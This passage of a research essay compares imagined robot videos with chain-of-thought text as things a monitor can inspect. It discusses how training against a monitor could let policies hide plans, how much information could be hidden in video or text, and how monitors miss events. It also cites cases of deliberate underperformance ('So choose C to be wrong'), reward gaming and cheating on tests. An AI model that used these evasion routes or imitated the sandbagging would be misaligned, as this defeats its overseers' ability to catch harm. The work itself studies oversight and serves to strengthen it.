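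How much performance a robot loses by hiding its plans should also depend on how familiar the task is. It could produce misleading videos on a practised task and hardly perform worse, but on a new task it would lose much of its ability if its actions stopped following the video. Unanticipated accidents are probably more common in new situations, which favours the monitor. But training against a monitor means repeating the same tasks thousands of times, which makes them familiar. A robot that starts out dependent on its video could therefore become less dependent on it during training that penalises what the video shows. These are inferences from policies that were not penalised for their videos.

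### Acting before the picture is finished

A robot can depend on imagining the future without producing a finished video of it. The video networks in these studies build a clip from noise over several passes, as diffusion models do. Zhou and colleagues took a policy trained to imagine the future and, without retraining it, stopped the video network after the first of ten passes. The future frames are still pure noise at that point, but the action network receives the internal features that the video network computed while processing them.

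That one pass delivered almost all of the benefit. On one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, it beat the policy without access to the future by 26 points in altered scenes and by 90 points on new tasks seen only on video. The nine further passes improved success by less than 2 points in any test and slightly reduced it in altered scenes. A policy trained specifically for single-pass use reached 79.5% on the full set of altered scenes, compared with 67.7% for the policy that completed its video. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar camera angle or lighting degrades the finished video, a problem the single-pass policy avoids by leaving the future as noise.

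Kapoor and colleagues found that using one pass in this simple form didn't train the action network well on DROID's more varied recordings. Random noise can lead to any of several plausible futures, so the generated video may not match the demonstration. In one example, a demonstrator closes the gripper at the hinge of a pair of tongs, while the video generated from random noise shows it squeezing the arms together. The action network is then trained to produce the demonstrator's actions from features of a different future.

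Their remedy runs the refinement process backwards to find, for each demonstration, the noise that would have produced the recorded future. The action network then learns from the features of a single pass starting from that noise. When the robot acts, the system draws new noise and again makes one pass. The resulting policy, iWAM, and a variant of it both act without generating a future. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials in new environments, and the variant reached 85.0% on the real arm.

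Engineers would have to complete the imagined video just for the monitor to inspect such a robot. This would probably work well before training added any penalty. Kapoor and colleagues also tested a policy that acts on a quickly completed future from the same video network. It succeeded in 92.5% of the simulated trials, so the completed future must contain nearly everything the arm needs.

A penalty on the completed picture would be riskier. The video network receives the current noise level as an input, so it can learn to behave differently in early and late passes. Training could then change the later passes, which only the monitor uses, without changing the first pass, which drives the arm. The result would be much like a Dreamer agent whose decoder learns to draw upright cups. Nobody appears to have tried such a penalty, and ordinary video training would work against this outcome on familiar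 scenes. A monitor that reads the features from the first pass would avoid the problem, as long as its outputs weren't used in training.

### Planning without pictures

Other agents plan well without anything that could be turned into a picture. One is Bansal and colleagues' controller, which in its best settings succeeded in at least 92% of trials in each of four simulated environments.

Their work also includes a case in which every imagined rollout looks right but the behaviour is wrong. A controller trained to reach the goal at the end of its planning period carries out only the first part of each plan, then plans again with a new deadline. In many cases it keeps approaching the goal and postponing its arrival. If someone rendered its plans, each video would end with the goal reached. The plans would poorly predict what the controller was going to do, even though the world model was accurate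 and the controller was hiding nothing. The researchers fixed this by training the controller to arrive as early as the recorded examples did and to stay there.

In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared how well plans predict behaviour. They trained four small agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, searched through a world model before each move. A third, DRC, had no world model, but its network ran several rounds of internal computation per move. Its designers had found that it played better with more rounds and concluded that it had learned to plan inside its network. The fourth, IMPALA, showed no sign of planning.

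The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time when given only the state of the game and the agent's current move, and 87% of the time when also given MuZero's favoured plan. Adding the hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions of those agents only moderately.

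If DRC does plan, its plan is much harder to use than MuZero's. Chung and colleagues noted that DRC's activations might contain a plan, or might just represent the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from. They left the question to later work on the network's inner workings. DRC matters to the hypothesis about hidden plans because it suggests that training on ordinary reward can produce something like planning in a network that was not built to predict the future. A robot with a world model could develop a second planner of this kind, which would not appear in its rendered rollouts.

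Chung and colleagues also tried to predict what DRC and IMPALA would do by letting each agent play inside a separately trained world model. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans. With a poor one, this method's predictions of actions generally suffered more than those based on plans. An agent can still make a usable plan with a bad model because search depends more on good estimates of reward than on good images. But an agent that acts on badly predicted images may do things it would never do in the real game.

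The predicted frames were sometimes wrong or incomplete. A world model that was too small showed a box passing through a wall. When a quarter of the agent's moves failed at random, the character gradually faded from the frames. When the game displayed the character's position unreliably, the character vanished from them. A person who saw only those frames would have known less about the agent's next moves than someone who read its planned actions.

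### What latent states leave out

Training does little to make an agent keep information that doesn't affect its task, and a decoder fitted afterwards can't recover what is missing. Chung and colleagues saw this when they painted one empty square of each Sokoban puzzle blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on that square. The activations of DRC and IMPALA, which had helped to predict actions, didn't help to predict these visits, probably because the networks ignored the colour. The world models represented the blue square when they were large enough, because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole scene.

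In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in robots. Their model, LeWAM, learns to predict latent states and actions and has no decoder. They added moving distractors to the scenes, such as two wobbling grey boxes that were larger than the objects the robot had to handle but never affected them. They fitted a linear formula to estimate positions from the latent states. In the table, 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The comparison models are a Dreamer agent and a world action model whose latent states come from an image compressor.

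| Task | LeWAM, robot and task objects | LeWAM, distractors | Dreamer, distractors | Image-compressing model, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Lift | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Can | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Square | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The designers wanted this, because a robot that ignores irrelevant objects can use its capacity for relevant ones. It is a drawback for a monitor, because a decoder fitted to LeWAM's latent states would probably omit the boxes or draw them in a typical place. This is an inference from the linear estimates, and a more flexible decoder might recover some trace of the boxes. Dreamer's low scores need the same caution, because its decoder isn't linear and may be able to draw distractors that a linear formula can't locate.

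The cup beside the kettle could go missing in the same way. Unlike a distractor, the cup can be knocked over by the arm, but if that never happened in the training recordings, the cup never affected anything the model had to predict. The rendered rollout might then show an empty table while the real cup falls. The monitor would approve the push, even though the agent had no hidden plan. Before applying any penalty, an engineer can check for this by testing whether the positions of objects that people care about can be read from the latent states. If they can at first but not after training against a monitor, the penalty may be the cause.

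Even a faithful decoder shows the viewer something different from what the robot uses. GlanceWAM keeps its imagined frame in latent form while it acts, and Wang and colleagues decoded some frames only for display. The decoded pictures had the right layout but coarser textures than the real scenes. A viewer could tell from them whether a cup is standing, but perhaps not whether it is cracked.

### What these robots had not learned

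The robot policies in the video experiments learned by imitating demonstrations, which doesn't train a robot to prefer a higher-reward shortcut over the behaviour it was shown. They also planned only a short way ahead, for example 32 actions for Fast-WAM and about three seconds for GlanceWAM. None of them had been penalised for what its video showed, so the measurements describe robots before any training against a monitor.

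These tests can still provide the baseline that a fair test of the hypothesis needs. If a robot arm followed an edited video before the penalty but ignored it afterwards, the penalty would have weakened the link between video and action.

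## Imagery and text compared as things to monitor

Baker and colleagues' coding model kept cheating after its written reasoning had come to look harmless, and this is still the clearest evidence that training against a monitor can produce obfuscation. How far that result applies to a robot's imagined videos depends on how images differ from text. Six properties of the trace, whether text or video, matter: how much the system needs it, how freely the system can change it, what it can express, how much can be hidden in it, how well a monitor can read it, and whether anyone can check it against later events.

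### How much the system needs the trace

In 2025, Google DeepMind found that language models struggled to disguise reasoning that a hard task required without losing accuracy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduced the finding with models from other companies. The evidence on images varies more from task to task. Fast-WAM handled familiar robot tasks without imagining the future, while other robots often failed in unfamiliar scenes when they didn't imagine it.

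Models that draw while they reason show a similar split. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied ThinkMorph, a model that can produce a picture partway through its written reasoning. They left out the picture, kept the question and the preceding text the same, and let the model continue to its answer.

| Task | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
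| Finding a route through a grid | 72.2% | 24.2% |
| Jigsaws, first set | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Jigsaws, second set | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Questions about visual details | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Reading bar charts | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Finding small objects in large photographs | 58.1% | 64.9% |

On the grids, replacing the model's drawing with a blank canvas, a copy of the original image or random noise reduced performance about as much as removing it, so the model needed the route it had drawn. On the second set of jigsaws, the model wrote its answer before drawing in 41% of cases, and it almost always kept that answer. Those drawings would have shown a monitor little about how the model chose its answer.

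A picture can also influence an answer without improving it. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) let four models request edits to an image, such as highlighting an object, and then showed them either the correct result or a plausible but wrong one. On questions about 3D scenes, the models averaged 63.4% when they reasoned in text alone, 63.6% with correct pictures and 50.0% with wrong ones. The drop with wrong pictures shows that the models relied on the pictures, which the first two scores alone would not have shown.

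In some models, even wrong pictures have little effect on accuracy. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained by reinforcement learning to zoom in on parts of a photograph. They either inserted mistakes into the written reasoning or replaced each enlarged region with the wrong part of the photograph. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of questions about fine details.

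| Model and questions | Mistakes in the text | Wrong region shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

The effects of the text are all statistically significant, while none of the effects of the images are. GPT-4o judged that the enlarged regions supported DeepEyes' answer in 50% of cases on V* Bench and Pixel-Reasoner's in 26%. But the models still had the whole photograph, so they could often answer without the enlargement, just as Fast-WAM could act from the camera image.

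Liu and colleagues blame the reward. It encouraged the models to zoom in but didn't depend on whether they had enlarged the right place. Their remedy adds a term to the usual rewards for accuracy and format:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m.$$

Here $r_s$ is 1 if another vision-language model can answer the question from the enlarged regions alone, and 0 if it can't. The factor $r_m$ is larger for smaller regions. Without $r_m$, the trained model selected huge regions, sometimes the entire photograph, which let the other model answer the question but defeated the purpose of zooming in.

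With both factors, the regions contained enough information to answer the question in 76% of cases on V* Bench, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Showing the wrong region now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, a small but statistically significant effect. GPT-4o measured the improvement and a different model supplied the reward, so the trained model hadn't just learned to satisfy one judge. Training on a verdict about images worked here, which is encouraging, but the verdict rewarded useful evidence and didn't penalise signs of bad behaviour, so it was aligned with the task in Kaufmann and colleagues' terms.

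A system's need for images is therefore less dependable than its need for written reasoning, especially on tasks it can do from its original input. The evidence is moderately strong because several groups removed or altered images directly, but the systems and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with text.

### How freely the system can reshape the trace

A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models can control their reasoning on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word.

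The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. The score of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

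OpenAI doesn't know why control was so low. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and did nothing to preserve the habit of following instructions about the reasoning. The tests used harmless instructions, such as writing in lowercase, as a stand-in for evasion, which may be easier or harder.

The newest models don't score this low. According to Forkast, a news site, the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it told them to. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, so control doesn't always decline as OLMo's did.

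No published study appears to measure the same ability for imagined video. In a simple test, researchers would tell a world action model to fetch the kettle and also to imagine the scene in grey, or with the cup outside the frame. They would count how often the video followed the second instruction while the arm still fetched the kettle.

Such a test could come out either way. Many video generators learn to follow detailed descriptions of a scene, which could make their output easy to reshape. But a robot's instruction usually describes the task rather than the video, and Dreamer 4's frame predictor doesn't receive the task at all. A typical robot can also learn about its monitor only through the effects of training. Deliberate reshaping is therefore a greater concern for text at present, but the comparison is weak because reshaping has been measured in only one of the two.

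### Reasons and outcomes

Text can state why a system is about to do something. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's 2025 monitorability tests, gives an example in which a model reads that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In one response, it reasons about getting a question wrong on purpose and concludes, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another, it gives a wrong answer without mentioning the warning, and the researchers can't tell whether it underperformed deliberately or didn't know the answer.

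A monitor of imagined video can almost never tell why an agent would take an action. A clip of the arm knocking the cup to the floor looks the same whether the arm's policy ignores cups, treats this one as an obstacle, or earns reward for breaking it. The monitor can still reject the push because the clip shows the harm, but the reason for the push matters for predicting what the arm will do in another room.

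Written reasons can be incomplete too. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found that monitors often detect the influence of an explicit instruction, because the model tends to mention it, but are less reliable when the influence is implicit.

With a language model, however, monitoring can include follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues asked models such questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies, which substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests. A video network can't explain why the cup fell, but an engineer can move the cup and request a new video. If the imagined arm takes a direct path to the kettle and hits the cup only when it is in the way, hitting the cup is probably incidental. If the arm goes out of its way to hit the cup wherever it stands, the policy has probably learned to knock it over.

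Imagery is more fragile than text as evidence about motives. This conclusion rests mostly on the nature of the two media and is supported by examples rather than a controlled comparison.

### Room for hidden information

Four seconds of 64-by-64-pixel video at ten frames per second could hide at most about 780,000 bits in changes of one brightness level. A 1,000-word chain of thought could hide 1,000 bits if every position offered a choice between two equally natural words. A robot would need far fewer bits than either to signal a hard push, but video can spread a faint pattern thinly enough to escape notice.

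Experiments with ThinkMorph suggest that its plan depends on little of the detail in a picture. The model normally refines a drawing from noise in 49 steps. When Lu and colleagues allowed only eight, starting from the same noise, it solved 69.7% of the grids instead of 72.2%. The rough and finished drawings led to the same route 65.8% of the time, about as often as two finished drawings that started from different noise. Most of the later steps therefore refined the texture without changing the plan. A model could use fine texture that the task doesn't need for other purposes, although ThinkMorph had no incentive to do so.

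CycleGAN shows that networks can learn to hide information in the fine detail of images. Evidence that they do the same in text is much weaker. Anthropic's paraphrase test gave no indication of a secret code in Mythos Preview's mathematics. Guan and colleagues saw no clear sign of one either, even when they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. That model mostly wrote less, and later filled its reasoning with single words such as "Weasel". The researchers thought hidden messages were unlikely but couldn't rule them out.

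Imagery is more fragile than text on this property too. The evidence for this is strong in image generators whose training rewarded hidden detail, but nothing in the Samsung study suggests that ordinary robot policies depend on faint patterns.

### What the monitor can see

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the system it inspects. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French for a monitor that can't read French. Today's language models read English well, and in OpenAI's tests, a monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only actions and answers. But during OpenAI's training runs, passages in a model's final answer occasionally misled text monitors, apparently because the model had written those passages to score well with a reward model.

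Judging video can go wrong even when the task is simple. In VR-Bench, a collection of maze tasks, a video generator has to show a ball rolling from the start to the goal. The official success measure checks only whether the ball ends near the goal. Lu and colleagues found that 75.0% of the released videos from Sora-2, an OpenAI video generator, pass this check, but only 23.6% show a valid route. Another official measure, which requires the ball to follow a reference path to within 1% of the frame's width, rejected more than 96% of the correct shortest routes drawn by a different generator. Lu and colleagues had to track the ball from cell to cell to get a sensible result.

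These were fixed rules. A vision-language model might notice a ball passing through a wall, but such models have also called a robot's task complete when it had only picked up the part. Monitors can also miss brief events. If the gripper touches someone's hand for a fifth of a second, a monitor that looks at one frame per second has a 20% chance of seeing it. A fallen cup is easier to detect because it stays on the floor in later frames.

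A monitor with better vision still can't detect an event that the video omits. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that its camera can't see. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the predicted path looks clear, and even a perfect viewer would approve it. Written reasoning could at least mention an obstacle outside the frame, provided the internal state still included it.

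Monitors of imagery are probably less reliable than monitors of text. The evidence for this is moderate, since most of it comes from judging whether a system completed a task, not whether it caused harm.

### Checking an imagined future against the real one

After a robot arm acts, engineers can compare the imagined images with what the camera recorded. A chain of thought may also contain predictions, such as that a program will pass its tests, but engineers can seldom check a stated reason against a later event.

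Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, turn this comparison into a number. Their world action model imagines a short series of latent frames $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_K$ and derives its actions from them. As the robot moves, an encoder converts the camera images into latent frames of the same kind, $z_1^{\text{real}},\dots,z_K^{\text{real}}$. The imagination-reality error is the mean squared difference between the two, averaged over the frames:

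$$b=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{MSE}\left(\hat z_k,\,z_k^{\text{real}}\right).$$

The researchers measured this error over the first three runs of actions in each attempt at a simulated task. The failure rate was 4.9% in the quarter of attempts with the smallest early errors and 21.2% in the quarter with the largest. The researchers had adjusted for the task and for how far the attempt had progressed, so hard tasks alone don't explain the trend. An awkward starting position could still have caused both the bad prediction and the failure.

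The error is known too late to prevent the action it concerns, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from features of the video while the video is being generated. The robot imagines several futures and chooses one by combining the predicted error with a measure of how steadily the actions took shape. This raised success in randomised scenes from 55.8% to 60.9% without retraining the world action model. Choosing at random among the futures gave 53.5%.

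Other systems also check predictions around the time they act. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a robot policy that reuses its video network to imagine and check each candidate action before executing it. In *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026), a reasoning model inspects a predicted video and names the visual cues it expects to see along the way. A person can then check for specific cues like these, such as whether a cup is still standing when the gripper reaches the kettle.

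A small error shows only that events went as the robot had imagined. If the arm imagines shoving the cup off the table and then does it, the two videos match, whatever its reason for the shove. They also match if the arm imagines sliding a box in front of the camera and then does that. A large error doesn't reveal a motive either, because a cup may slide further than anyone could have predicted.

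Averaging can also hide a small accident. Suppose the cup accounts for 1% of the latent numbers, and the prediction is ten times worse there than elsewhere. The average error rises by only 9%, and a change in lighting might easily raise it more. If the encoder ignores cups, the accident doesn't affect the error at all. Engineers could reduce both problems by comparing the positions of important objects directly, but this still wouldn't cover plans that the robot imagined and didn't execute.

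Even with these limits, imagery's clearest advantage is that it can be checked against what the camera later records. If an agent imagines a standing cup and then knocks it over, the imagined and recorded images won't match, as long as the cup falls in view of the camera and within the imagined period. There is good evidence that researchers can measure such mismatches, but only this one study links them to failure, and nobody has used them to look for obfuscation.

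| Property | More fragile in | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the trace | Imagery, mainly on familiar tasks | Moderate |
| Resistance to deliberate reshaping | Text, in the newest models | Weak, with no measurements for video |
| Ability to state a reason | Imagery | Follows mostly from the medium |
| Freedom from hidden information | Imagery | Strong for image generators, weak for robots |
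| Competence of the monitor | Imagery | Moderate, mostly from judging task success |
| Comparison with later events | Text | Good for measuring mismatches, untested for obfuscation |

### Measuring the monitorability of rendered rollouts

Guan and colleagues designed their tests so that the monitor could receive traces other than text, such as actions or activations. They score a monitor by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate:

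$$\text{g-mean}^2=\mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of falling cups and clears 90% of safe pushes scores 0.72, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score is useful for comparing an agent before and after training, when the number of accidents may change. If falls drop from 20% of pushes to 1%, the accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm rises from 80% to 99%, but its score stays at zero.

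The tests come in three kinds, and each could be adapted to rendered rollouts. *Intervention evaluations* change something in the system's input and ask whether the monitor can detect its influence. For example, researchers might tell the arm to hurry in half of the trials. If it shoves the cup in 70% of those trials and in 20% of the others, the instruction must account for at least

$$\frac{0.7-0.2}{0.7}\approx 71\%$$

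of the shoves in the hurried trials. A monitor gets full credit for sensitivity if it attributes at least that share of them to the instruction. The researchers tell it in every trial that the arm received the instruction, so that it has to look for evidence in the trace.

One weakness of video is that a monitor could score well on these tests by recognising shoves rather than the effect of hurrying. If it attributed every shove to the instruction to hurry, it would get full credit for sensitivity and lose only a little for false alarms in the other trials. Guan and colleagues' version of the score would give it about 0.89. To guard against this shortcut, Guan and colleagues use handmade examples in which the intervention is present but didn't cause the behaviour. A robotics version could include scenes in which the arm has to move the cup whether or not it has been told to hurry.

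*Process evaluations* use problems that have only a few possible solutions. In one physics question, a model must calculate the speed of a short-lived particle, and experts listed three acceptable routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those routes in its reasoning. A similar test for a robot could put the kettle in a cabinet whose only openings are a sliding door and a hinged door. Whenever the robot gets the kettle out, its imagined video should show the arm opening one of the doors. The video must be long enough to cover the whole task.

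In *outcome-property evaluations*, the monitor predicts something that researchers can establish independently. Guan and colleagues gave models programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. Engineers could likewise arrange a table so that the arm can't reach the kettle in time without knocking over the cup. A floor sensor would record whether the cup fell, and the monitor would predict this from the imagined video alone. This kind of evaluation comes closest to testing the hypothesis about hidden plans, because it would detect harmless-looking videos that accompany harmful actions.

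A useful set of tests would cover many kinds of harm. When Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three particular topics in its reasoning, monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations. A robot penalised for generating videos of falling cups might likewise pass every test that didn't involve cups.

Two studies have applied these tests beyond ordinary language models, though in both the monitor still reads text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that refines blocks of text from noise, much as video networks refine frames, and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model. Refining from noise evidently doesn't by itself make a trace uninformative, although the model still writes one block after another, which may help keep it monitorable. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*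 (2026) adapted the tests to images by asking whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning if the answer came from the picture or from a misleading hint.

*Chain-of-Image Generation* offers two measures for traces made of images. *Readability* requires each step to add one change that a viewer can recognise from the image alone. To test this, the researchers had a vision-language model look for a requested attribute before and after the step that added it. Scores rose from 13 to 89 out of 100 for colours, from 60 to 81 for shapes and from 9 to 75 for textures. *Causal relevance* requires each step to have a lasting effect on the final image. To test this, the researchers changed the colour requested in one step and looked for the new colour. It scored 1 in the original sequence, 85 immediately after the altered step and 90 in the final image.

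The second result partly reflects the design, because each step edits the image from the step before. Testing whether rendered rollouts are causally relevant would require measuring their effect on the arm's movement, as the tests with edited futures did. CycleGAN's perfectly readable maps showed that readability isn't enough without causal relevance.
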